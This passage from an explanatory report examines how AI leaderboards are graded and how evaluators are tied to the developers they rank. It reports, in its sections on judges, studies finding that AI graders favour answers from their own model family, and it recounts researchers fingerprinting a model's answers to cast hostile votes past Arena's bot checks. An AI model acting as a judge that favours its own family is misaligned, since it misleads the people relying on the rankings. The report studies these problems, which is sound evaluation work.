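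Ties could account for another part of the difference. If only one side called a tie in 150 of Surge's 260 disagreements, and the two sides picked opposite winners in the other 110, counting a tie against a win as half a disagreement would lower the rate from 52% to 37%. If there were no ties, however, 52% is about the rate Surge would have got by comparing its judgments with coin tosses.

Even unreliable votes can produce a good ranking. Suppose experts would prefer model A to model B on 70% of requests, and a user gives the same verdict as the experts 60% of the time. Users then prefer A on 54% of requests (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). A few thousand votes are enough to put A above B, although A's lead on the Elo scale shrinks from 147 points to 28. This only works if the users' mistakes don't depend on which model wrote the answer. If B writes long, well-formatted answers and most mistakes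 are in its favour, B may rank higher however many people vote.

Surge sells expert rating, so it benefits if developers think free votes are worthless. To check its figure, outsiders would need the 500 votes and the rule for choosing them. They would also need to know who reviewed each vote, how the reviewers treated ties, and whether they could see the user's choice or the models' names. Having several experts review each vote independently would show how often experts disagree with one another. If they disagreed 40% of the time, a 52% disagreement with users would be much weaker evidence against user votes.

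Even then, 500 votes would be too few to show that the ranking is wrong, because a table of 50 models contains 1,225 pairs. To test it, someone would have to collect far more expert verdicts and recalculate the ranking from them. Arena has published enough votes for a group without a stake in the result to try this.

### Careless and hostile votes

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) used 55,000 of those published votes, covering 64 models, to test how easily bad votes could change the ranking. They treated the original votes as correct, picked three models, and replaced some votes with either random choices or votes for one of the three.

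| Model | Original place | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Hostile votes moved Llama 2 13B by eleven places in the ranking. Zhao and colleagues summarise the effect as a change of up to five places, which is right for careless votes but not for hostile ones.

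The careless votes are less worrying than they look because random choices push all the scores closer together and don't favor any model. The ranks changed mostly because models in the middle of the table had similar scores. Llama 2 13B fell two places when 5% of the votes were random and rose five when 10% were. The three models' scores were also easier to disturb because together they appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons. Nobody knows what share of Arena's real voters are careless.

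A hostile voter pushes the ranking in one direction, and a developer can do this even when the models' names are hidden. The developer knows how likely its own model is to produce each word, so it can send a request to the site and test whether either answer probably came from that model. The detector that Zhao and colleagues built recognised between 91% and 100% of the target model's answers, and it wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other models' answers to the target. In October 2024 they got 100 automated requests past the live site's bot checks, voting for a tie each time to avoid distorting the ranking.

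Arena limits how often one internet address can vote and looks for unusual voting patterns, but these filters also flag honest users. LMSYS tested one on 25 bad users, who had typed repetitive or meaningless requests, and 25 normal users. At a strict setting, it flagged 13 of the bad users and one normal user. At a looser setting, it flagged 21 of the bad users and eight normal users.

Removing voters who disagree with everyone else would not work well either, because on open-ended requests careful voters are almost impossible to tell from careless ones. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science undergraduates compare essays on questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, but their agreement beyond chance, measured by a version of kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27.

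### How Arena and Scale have responded

Arena's main answer to the complaint about formatting is called style control. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, describe the method, which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + style advantage of A))

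The calculation uses the same votes to estimate each model's strength and the effect of each style feature. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's longer answers give it a style advantage of 0.25. A will win 56% of comparisons, which would normally give it a lead of about 43 Elo points. Style control attributes those extra wins to length and gives both models the same strength.

This removes much of the reward for padding, but it also penalises answers that needed to be long, since the formula doesn't measure whether the extra words were useful. Nor can it correct votes for confident errors, such as the claims about Dorothy and the cake pan, which won for reasons other than their headings.

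Arena also publishes a ranking for expert prompts, which are prompts that look as if a specialist wrote them. The person who writes the prompt also votes, so a difficult legal prompt is more likely to get a vote from someone who knows the law. But Arena selects these prompts by their content and does not check the voter's qualifications.

Scale AI took the opposite approach and started with voters it already knew. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) describes a leaderboard that Scale launched in September 2025 with votes from contributors to Outlier, its platform for data work. Contributors can use leading models for free in an app called Playground, which occasionally shows them two answers and asks which is better. They can skip any vote or opt out altogether. As on Arena, they don't know which models wrote the answers. Scale turns the votes into Elo-type scores with confidence intervals.

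Scale has verified its contributors' country, age, education, language and profession, so it can rank models separately for different groups. At launch, ChatGPT led among people aged 30 to 50, while Gemini did better with users who wrote in other languages than with those who wrote in English. Arena's anonymous votes can't support such comparisons. A hostile developer would also find it harder to get onto Scale's Outlier platform than onto an open website.

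Showdown is still a poll of users. Nobody asks the voters to check facts or restricts them to subjects they know, so a verified physician may vote on answers about cooking. Gu criticises other leaderboards for relying on hobbyists, but people who rate AI for a living are not typical users either. Years of following rating instructions may have shaped their preferences.

Scale also promises to wait more than 60 days before selling data collected in the same way as its live leaderboard data. This stops developers from training on the votes that currently determine their rank. But developers could still use older votes to learn the same contributors' tastes, which probably change slowly.

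### Where AI graders match experts

In LMSYS's test, GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as often as users did. AI graders have improved since then, but their accuracy depends heavily on the kind of judgment required.

AI graders do best when an expert has specified exactly what to look for. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Google DeepMind benchmark in which models use drawings, scans and charts to produce professional documents. Three experts checked each of 50 pieces of work against criteria such as whether a spreadsheet contained the right value. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and the AI grader agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time.

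The experts were still clearly better. They almost never disagreed with one another, so nearly all of the grader's 3.8% disagreement with them was error. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most of the experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. At those rates, a model that met 70% of the criteria would score 70.7%, and one that met 60% would score 61.6%. The models would stay in the same order and the gap between them would shrink by about one point, which is a small loss given that the grader can grade every new model in hours. Singh and colleagues tested only the more important criteria, and acknowledge that the disagreement rate might differ for minor formatting points.

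The criteria in HealthBench leave more to judgment, for example whether an answer expresses enough uncertainty. OpenAI measured its grader there with macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria that physicians consider met and those they consider unmet. A grader that passed everything would agree with the physicians 77% of the time but score only about 0.44. In 2025 OpenAI reported a score of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. In *MeditronFO*, an account of building open medical models, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, on the same judgments. It scored 0.698, and the physicians scored 0.672 when compared with one another.

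A grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without being better at medicine, if it reliably gives the most common opinion. Suppose four physicians split three to one on a case. A grader that gives the majority opinion matches three of the four, or 75%. Each physician in the majority matches two of three colleagues, and the dissenter matches none, so the physicians average 50%. Giving the majority opinion is useful for scoring, but it doesn't help in cases where the dissenter is right.

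Two graders with nearly the same accuracy can also give very different scores. On the full benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 59.9% when Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemma as the grader, while OpenAI had reported 53.0% with GPT-4.1. On the subset that uses only criteria shared by many conversations, Gemma gave 84.2% and GPT-4.1 gave 90.6%. The physicians had checked the graders only on these shared criteria, so the test could not show how lenient Gemma was on the criteria written for single conversations. The 6.9-point difference on the full benchmark is much larger than GPT-6 Astra's 2.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5 on HealthBench Professional, so scores from different graders should not appear in one ranking.

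### Where graders do worse

GDPval's graders have no list of criteria to apply. Patwardhan and colleagues built an AI grader from GPT-5 that agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. They gave each verdict a value of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie:

agreement = 1 − the difference between the two values

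When one rater calls a tie and another picks a winner, the comparison therefore counts as 50% agreement. Someone who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% without opening any of the files, so the useful range is about 50% to 71%, and the grader's score is roughly three quarters of the way up it.

The grader also had no internet access, could run only one programming language, and sometimes displayed documents in the wrong fonts. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for such reasons and do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

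Written criteria probably miss appearance, among other things. GPT-5's win rate with human graders rose by five points once it inspected its pages as images. But when Singh and colleagues graded Gemini 4 Carbon's GDPval work against a rubric, its score was almost the same without an image-viewing tool (88.2%) as with one (88.1%). These are different models, and Gemini may make fewer visible mistakes. However, a rubric about figures and contents would give the same score even if the pages looked worse.

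The worst reported result for an AI grader comes from creative writing. Surge AI says that the grader behind EQ-Bench, a creative-writing leaderboard that uses Claude 3.7 as its judge, agreed with expert writers "as little as 43%" of the time. In one case, a distraught mother needed a text message to send her partner. The grader preferred the reply that read like an FAQ page and praised its "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure". Several judges had unanimously rejected the college story full of metaphors. The grader marked it down for verbosity and "poetic overload" but preferred it on seven other qualities, including coherence.

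If there were no ties, 43% would be worse than tossing a coin, which suggests that the grader consistently rewards something the writers dislike. But "as little as" implies that other samples gave higher figures, and Surge publishes neither those figures nor the sample size. It also doesn't report how often its writers agree with one another. If they agreed only 60% of the time, no grader could score very high. Surge sells these writers' services, so this figure needs the same checks as the one about Arena.

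These results differ mainly in how much the grader has to judge. When a criterion gives the correct total for a budget, an expert has already decided what matters, and the grader only has to find the number. A grader asked which story is better must also choose the standard, and tends to choose features that are easy to recognise, such as metaphors or tidy structure. Professional preferences fall in between because they depend partly on facts that anyone could check and partly on ideas about what a client would like.

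A newer or more capable model is not necessarily a better grader. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared several models' verdicts with those of clinicians who had unanimously preferred one answer or called a tie. Gemma 4 31B matched the clinicians' verdict 76.4% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, matched it 65.5% of the time. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than Gemma's.

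### Good rankings from weak graders

Like users' votes, an AI grader can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank models well. Remeli and Hardt tested this on five benchmarks with known answers. They asked a small model, gpt-oss-20b, which of two answers was more likely to be correct, without showing it the answer key. On four of the benchmarks, the resulting ranking ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently from the true ranking.

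The fifth, SimpleQA, consists of questions about obscure facts, many of which the small model couldn't answer. The model put 11 of the 55 pairs in the wrong order when it compared answers, and 21 when it graded each answer separately as right or wrong. Even a judge that can't answer a question may detect that one answer looks more plausible than another, and these small advantages add up over thousands of comparisons. In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, yet the more accurate model still tended to win. This was partly because the judge favored answers that repeated themselves after giving the result, which the better models happened to do more often.

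That last finding is a reason for caution, because a developer could train a bad model to repeat itself. The benchmarks also had correct answers, and Remeli and Hardt kept only models whose accuracy differed by at least one percentage point. Their results therefore provide little evidence about judging stories or comparing leading models that are nearly equal.

### A shared preference for one family of models

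High average agreement with experts can also hide favouritism. Suppose experts compare two equally good models 1,000 times and prefer each one 500 times. One AI grader makes 100 mistakes, half in each direction, so the result remains 500 to 500. Another also makes 100 mistakes, but all of them favour its own developer's model, so the result is 600 to 400. Both graders agree with the experts 90% of the time, but the second gives its developer's model a lead of about 70 Elo points.

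To find such a bias, an evaluator has to measure agreement separately for each developer's models. Patwardhan and colleagues did this and found that their GPT-5 grader agreed less with professionals on work by capable OpenAI models. They link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Better work is also harder to tell apart from a professional's, which lowers agreement for any grader, but the gap between the grader and the professionals was smaller for other companies' models.

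Remeli and Hardt, by contrast, found that correcting for a judge's preference for models from its own family barely changed their rankings. The tasks may explain the difference, since a judge has less room for favouritism when looking for the correct answer to a mathematics problem than when choosing the better slide deck.

One precaution is to use another company's model as the grader. Singh and colleagues, who work for Google, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and they point out that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they tested. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a bias toward OpenAI's models, because Astra might have scored even lower with a different grader.

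Artificial Analysis uses a panel of AI judges for GDPval-AA, its AI-graded version of GDPval. According to the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models attempt the tasks with access to a command line and the web, and the scores come from blind pairwise comparisons. Each model tries the 220 public tasks once, and the scale is set by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The scores therefore compare models with each other, whereas OpenAI's version compares them with professionals. An earlier version, described in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, used Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge, and GPT-5.2 led it with 1428 points. That score can't be compared with current ones because the judge and the reference model have changed.

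For AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Artificial Analysis says it uses three judges to reduce their bias towards models from their own families. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash share the pairwise comparisons, with one judge deciding each. This should work well for comparisons between the three companies with a judge on the panel. If each judge picked its own family's model 60% of the time when two answers were equally good, the biases would cancel out between a Claude and a GPT model, and the third judge would be neutral. But DeepSeek has no judge, so a Claude model would beat an equally good DeepSeek model 53.3% of the time, the average of 60%, 50% and 50%. This would give Claude a lead of about 23 Elo points.

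GDPval-AA can rank new models without waiting for professionals to grade them. But Patwardhan and colleagues measured the 66% agreement for their own GPT-5 grader, so it doesn't show that a different panel is reliable.

### Correcting a cheap grader with a few experts

An evaluator does not have to choose between grading everything with experts and trusting the AI. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, a proposal for testing AI systems inside companies, recommend a method called prediction-powered inference. The AI grades every answer, experts grade a small random sample of the same answers, and the evaluator subtracts the AI's average error:

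corrected score = average AI grade on all answers − average of (AI grade − expert grade) on the sample

Suppose the AI grades 1,000 answers and passes 80% of them. Experts check 100 of these answers at random. The AI had passed 81 of the 100, and the experts pass 70, so the AI was too generous by 11 percentage points. The corrected score is 80 − 11, or 69%. Ali and colleagues note that this correction removes the AI's bias no matter how inaccurate the AI is, although an inaccurate grader leaves more uncertainty.

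How much expert time this saves depends on how closely the AI grader agrees with the experts. With the 100 expert grades alone, the margin of error would be about nine points either way. If the AI passed 13 answers that the experts failed and failed two that they passed, the corrected estimate would have a margin of about 7.7 points, which would require about 136 expert grades without the AI. If the AI and the experts disagreed on only four answers, the margin would be about 4.6 points, which would otherwise require around 380 expert grades.

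Adding grades from an AI that agreed with experts only 66% of the time, with its errors split evenly between passes and failures, would widen the margin of error from nine points to about 12. Statisticians can avoid this by giving the AI's grades less weight, but then those grades add little. The method therefore saves the most money on factual criteria, where AI graders were already good, and the least on matters of taste.

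For a leaderboard, experts would also have to check a sample of each model's answers. A correction calculated from one company's answers would not account for any bias in favour of another's, and Gemma's errors on HealthBench went in opposite directions for different kinds of criteria. Checking 100 answers per model would take 2,800 expert grades for a leaderboard of 28 models. That would be enough to detect a 15-point bias in favour of one developer, but not to rank two models that are two points apart.

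## Who owns and pays the companies that publish rankings?

Five kinds of tie connect evaluators with the developers they rank. *Ownership* means that a developer, or an investor in one, holds shares in the evaluator. *Sales* means that developers buy something from the evaluator, such as training data or private tests. *Funding* means that a developer helps pay for making or running a published test. *Access* covers what each side lets the other see or use, such as unreleased models or test questions. *Personnel* means that the same person holds, or recently held, a post on both sides.

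| Evaluator | Owners | What ranked developers pay it for | Latest revenue figure | What it has disclosed | Strongest tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Meta (49%, non-voting), venture funds, founder and staff | Training data, evaluation tools | $870 million (2024) | Meta's stake, rules on customers' data | Ownership, by Meta |
| Arena | Founders, venture funds, University of California | Analysis of users' votes | $100 million annualised (June 2026) | Investors, total revenue | Custom |
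| Surge AI | Mainly its founder | Training data and environments, new benchmarks | Over $1 billion (2024) | Who cites its benchmarks | Custom |
| Mercor | Founders, venture funds | Training data, evaluation | $2 billion annualised (June 2026) | Investors, valuation | Custom |
| Epoch AI | None (non-profit) | Commissioned mathematics problems | No comparable figure | OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, since December 2024 | Funding and access, with OpenAI |
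| Artificial Analysis | Founders, early investors | Subscriptions, private testing | None published | The kinds of service it sells | Custom |

### Scale AI: who owns it and who controls it

Meta announced on 12 June 2025 that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left with a small group of employees to lead Meta's AI work. Meta had been a customer since 2019, and according to Fortune (2025), Scale said the agreement would "substantially expand" their commercial relationship. Meta is a part-owner and customer of Scale, which also ranks Meta's models.

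Estrada (2026) reports in *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* that Meta's 49% stake in Scale carries no votes. Meta therefore cannot use its shares to elect directors or block decisions. If its shares otherwise have the same rights as the rest, Meta would still receive 49 cents of every dollar that Scale paid to shareholders. The other shareholders, who include the venture firms Accel and Index Ventures, hold the votes, but Scale has not published how many each of them has.

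Meta has no vote at Scale, but it has influence through Wang, who is now both Meta's chief AI officer and the chair of Scale's board. Just after the deal, Scale compared Wang's role to that of any outside director. By July 2026, it was giving him the more senior title of "Founder and Chairman of the Board" in its announcement that the board had appointed a new chief executive, Francis deSouza. Choosing and dismissing the chief executive is usually a board's most important power.

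DeSouza also comes from a ranked developer, Google, where he was chief operating officer of Google Cloud (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*). His tie is weaker than Wang's because he has left Google, while Wang still works for Meta.

### What Scale has promised

Six days after the deal, Scale promised in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) that Meta would have no access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information, and that Meta's contracts would carry the same restrictions as everyone else's. Scale also said that Wang would stay out of daily management and that directors must withdraw from matters in which they have a conflict, including those that would expose them to competitors' secrets. Two weeks later, the interim chief executive, Jason Droege, repeated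 in a Bloomberg interview (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025) that Meta would get no preferential access.

These promises cover customers' secrets. The statement doesn't mention the SEAL leaderboards or say who decides which models and tests appear on them. The recusal rule might keep Wang out of such decisions, but only if Scale regards ranking Meta's models as a conflict. When Scale AI launched the leaderboards in May 2024, it called itself a "third-party model evaluator". Meta was already a customer at the time but held no such stake.

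Scale still ranks Meta's models. In March 2026 it extended SEAL's work into a larger research group, Scale Labs. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) notes that leading developers cite SEAL benchmarks when they release models. On DistressBench, a test of how well models support people in a crisis, Scale Labs ranks two of Meta's Muse models first and second, with scores of 88.39 and 84.88. On a visual reasoning test on the same page, the top three models come from Google and OpenAI.

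Scale relies on the companies it ranks to supply the models for Showdown, its user-vote ranking. Showdown's voters receive no pay, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). They take part in exchange for free use of models that normally cost hundreds of dollars a month. Scale hasn't said what it pays for the models, and a discount from one of the companies would be worth a lot of money.

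### The customers who left Scale

Google was Scale's largest customer. It spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of Scale's deal with Meta, Google was planning to leave, according to five unnamed sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Microsoft was also pulling back from Scale, and Elon Musk's xAI wanted to leave. OpenAI had decided months earlier to reduce its work with Scale. Its finance chief said after the deal that OpenAI would remain a customer, but less than a week later Fortune (2025) reported that it was phasing out the work.

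The developers who left Scale worried that Meta might learn their research plans, according to the people Reuters spoke to, because customers show Scale's workers prototypes and private data. Their departures are not evidence that they distrusted Scale's rankings. Scale's competitors described the problem as one of neutrality, but they had a financial reason to do so. One of them, Labelbox, expected to gain hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue.

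It is unclear how much Scale now earns from Meta's rivals. The customers Estrada names are the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of War. But Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, describes the team that lost dozens of jobs in early December as serving OpenAI and Google, among others. The two companies may still buy from Scale or have come back, or the description may be out of date. In the same week, Scale AI said in *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026) that it was deepening its work with the leading AI laboratories, but it did not name any.

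Scale is becoming less dependent on AI developers. Dina reports that Scale's business of building AI applications for companies and governments is on course to overtake its data business within 18 months of July 2026. As that happens, losing a developer as a customer would matter less to Scale, while Meta's 49% stake remains. That makes ownership Scale's strongest tie, followed closely by Wang's two posts.

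### Arena: paid by the developers it ranks

As a Berkeley research project, Arena relied on sponsors, including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns. It became a company in 2025 and has announced three rounds of investment since then:

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $600 million | None |
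| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

Arena's revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025. The service sells developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform, based on the judgments of the site's users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, or roughly $8 million a month. In an October announcement quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena said that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use, and that it was beginning to fill this role.

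Arena's customers pay by usage. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says the bill rises with the number of test campaigns, comparisons, votes and prompts. Arena's income therefore depends on how many models developers build and how often they choose to test them there. Customers aren't tied to a long subscription, so they can also cut their spending quickly. Arena has published only its total revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from any one developer.

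A headline for a podcast episode, TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, is accurate about this revenue. It would be misleading about the investment, because none of the leading AI developers appears among the investors that Arena has announced. The connection there is indirect. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the leaders of the October round, with Salesforce Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz among the other participants. All four have also invested in developers that Arena ranks:

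- Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2025 and was an early backer of the French developer Mistral.
- Khosla Ventures was the first venture capital firm to invest in OpenAI.
- Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI.
- Salesforce Ventures has invested in Anthropic.

Such a fund may have more money at stake in the developer than in Arena. If it owned 10% of Arena and 1% of a developer worth $500 billion, its Arena shares would be worth $310 million at October's valuation and its developer shares would be worth $5 billion. But the four funds have backed competing developers, so they would not all want the same model to win, and minority investors do not normally decide how a company counts users' votes. The developers' own payments to Arena are a stronger tie than shared investors, because developers can see their results and decide whether to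 keep paying.

The University of California's investment arm also has a stake in Arena. It led the January funding round with the venture firm Felicis, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Researchers at the university, where Arena began, may therefore study a company their employer has invested in. Arena also funds independent research on evaluation through an academic partnership programme, so some of the people best qualified to criticise its methods may receive money from it.

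Arena is also tied to a model developer through Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded both Arena and Databricks. Databricks is a data company that released its own language model in 2024 and sells access to models from other developers. Developers also let Arena's users try models before release, which gives the site something its competitors lack. The terms of this early access are part of the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper critical of Arena.

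### Surge AI and Mercor: training the models they test

Edwin Chen founded Surge AI in 2020. By mid-2025 the company had taken no outside investment, although it was considering doing so. Its revenue exceeded $1 billion in 2024. Its customers have included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Surge sells them human ratings, rubrics and training environments. The environments are simulated workplaces or programs where a model practises tasks and receives a score.

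Surge uses its benchmarks to advertise this business. In one post, Surge AI reports that Anthropic cited two of them, GDP.pdf and Riemann-bench, in the system card for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model). GDP.pdf tests whether models can work with complicated professional documents, and Riemann-bench consists of research-level mathematics. Surge ends the post by inviting laboratories to have their models evaluated on these benchmarks or to commission new ones in their own fields. Anthropic's citation thus helps Surge find customers, and a respected test written by outsiders helps Anthropic show that its model is good, so both companies can benefit even if neither pays the other.

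Surge also does more for developers than supply data in bulk. It provided the experts for AdvancedIF, the benchmark Meta designed, and Microsoft has commissioned a comparative study from it. According to another post on its website, Surge's reinforcement learning brought an Nvidia model close to the performance of the leading models. A company in this position can be paid to improve a model and then publish a ranking that includes it.

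Mercor similarly supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and publishes the APEX rankings of their models. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $2 billion in June 2026, and investors valued the company at $10 billion in October 2025. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's income multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than what the company has actually received.

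Developers spend far more on training data than on evaluation. Google alone had planned to pay Scale $200 million in 2025, twice Arena's annualised revenue from all its customers in June 2026. A human-data company that offends a large developer could therefore lose more than Arena earns in a year. But Surge and Mercor could stop publishing rankings and keep most of their income, whereas Arena's whole business depends on people believing its results.

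### FrontierMath: a test that OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI is a non-profit research group, so it has no shareholders. For much of its existence, its largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Epoch AI's best-known tie to a developer is with OpenAI, over a single benchmark.

Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems, in November 2024. Its paper did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the paper at the same time. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know who was paying until then, and the arrangement drew public criticism in January 2025.

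Epoch then said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch was still preparing that set when OpenAI announced o3's score. OpenAI had agreed orally not to train models on the material. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

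Afterwards Epoch began to state OpenAI's ownership and access alongside the benchmark and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access from the start. When it added a harder tier in 2025, again with OpenAI's money, it disclosed the funding and withheld 20 of the 50 problems from OpenAI. OpenAI remained the only developer with access to most of the questions and answers.

OpenAI's tie to Epoch was unusual because it combined funding with access to the test. A customer of Arena or Mercor may have influence over the company that tests it, but OpenAI also had most of the answer key. Unlike Meta's stake in Scale, the arrangement gave OpenAI no share of Epoch and did not extend to Epoch's other research.

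### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis publishes its main rankings for free. It earns money from subscriptions to more detailed data, sold largely to companies choosing between AI systems, and from private testing, whose customers include AI developers. Its founders say that nobody can pay for a place or a better result on the public site. They have not published the company's revenue or how much of it comes from developers, so outsiders can tell that its main tie to developers is selling to them, but not how much it depends on those sales.

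One of Artificial Analysis's early investors was AI Grant, a start-up programme run by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both joined Meta in 2025. This connection to Meta is much looser than Scale's, because an early investor in a start-up normally has a small stake and no part in its daily work. Developers also often give Artificial Analysis a model shortly before launch so that its scores are ready at launch. Even an evaluator that refuses payment may need help from developers. METR, for example, has not charged developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free use of their models.

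## Can commercial ties change a ranking, and is there evidence that they have?

A commercial tie could change a ranking in at least three ways, even if every rater is honest. Raters who wrote training data for a model may prefer its answers when they later judge it. A developer may test many versions of a model and reveal only the best score. A customer who pays for a comparison may publish it only if its own model wins.

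The clearest case of a misleading result is Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena in April 2025. Meta caused it by choosing which model to submit. The other cases are weaker, and none shows an evaluator changing scores to please a customer.

Proving that a commercial tie distorted a result requires comparing the published result with the one that would have appeared without the tie, or without the choices the tie allowed. A calculation or laboratory experiment can make distortion plausible. The fact that a high-ranked developer buys from the evaluator, on its own, creates only an appearance of bias.

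### Raters who also train the model

A human-data company can use the same people to write example answers for a customer's model and to judge that model against its rivals. Blind evaluation doesn't fully prevent favouritism here. A model trained on the raters' answers picks up their habits, such as how long their answers are and when they add a warning, and the raters may mistake those habits for quality.

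Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, simulated this with two imaginary companies that both sell training data and rank models. GPT-4o stood in for the human staff of one company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the staff of the other. Bansal and Maini chose these two models because they had almost the same score on Chatbot Arena and so should be about equally good judges. Each wrote answers to 10,000 requests. Bansal and Maini then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. The two trained models answered 805 new requests, and GPT-4o and Claude each picked the better answer in every pair.

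| Judge | Chose the model trained by GPT-4o | Chose the model trained by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Each row adds up to 803, two short of the full set. The measure of bias compares how often a model won with its own teacher as judge and with the other judge:

self-bias = (wins with own teacher − wins with other judge) / (wins with both judges) × 100

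This is (407 − 314) / (407 + 314), or 12.9%, for GPT-4o and (489 − 396) / (489 + 396), or 10.5%, for Claude. Bansal and Maini conclude that each judge favours its own student model.

The two percentages are one finding, however. Both reflect the same difference of 93 votes, because each judge cast 803 votes and every vote that one model loses goes to the other. The results would look the same if the two models were equally good and only Claude was biased, or if Claude's pupil was better and only GPT-4o was biased. Telling these explanations apart would take a third judge that had trained neither model.

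Still, a difference of 93 votes is far too large to be due to chance, and it would matter on a leaderboard. In Bansal and Maini's Elo simulation, the model trained by GPT-4o scores 1003 when GPT-4o judges and 959 when Claude does. The other model gains the 44 points that the first loses, so the first model's 7-point lead becomes an 81-point deficit.

The effect would probably be smaller with human raters. In the experiment, one AI wrote all the training answers for a model and then judged it, and language models are known to recognise and prefer their own writing. A company's raters have varied habits, and large developers buy data from several suppliers. However, Bansal and Maini simulated what they consider the mildest case, in which the companies keep their test questions and answer templates out of the training data. The experiment also omits the incentive for a company that sells both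 training data and evaluations to write test questions that suit its customers' models.

The closest evidence with human experts is the small model that improved on ComplexConstraints after training on Surge's companion set, though part of that gain was real progress. This kind of bias is plausible but unproven in commercial rankings. Bansal and Maini illustrated it with a mock leaderboard and noted in the caption that they did not see the effect in Scale's SEAL rankings.

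### The best of many versions

Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model on Arena, each with a true score of 1200. Each measured score depends partly on which users happened to vote, so some come out too high and others too low. If the standard error, the typical size of this error, is 10 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1215 on average. A developer that publishes this score and withdraws the other nine versions gains about 15 points without improving the model.

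The general rule is:

expected excess = c × standard error

Here c depends only on the number of versions. It is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

| Equally good versions tested | Excess if the standard error is 10 | Excess if the standard error is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

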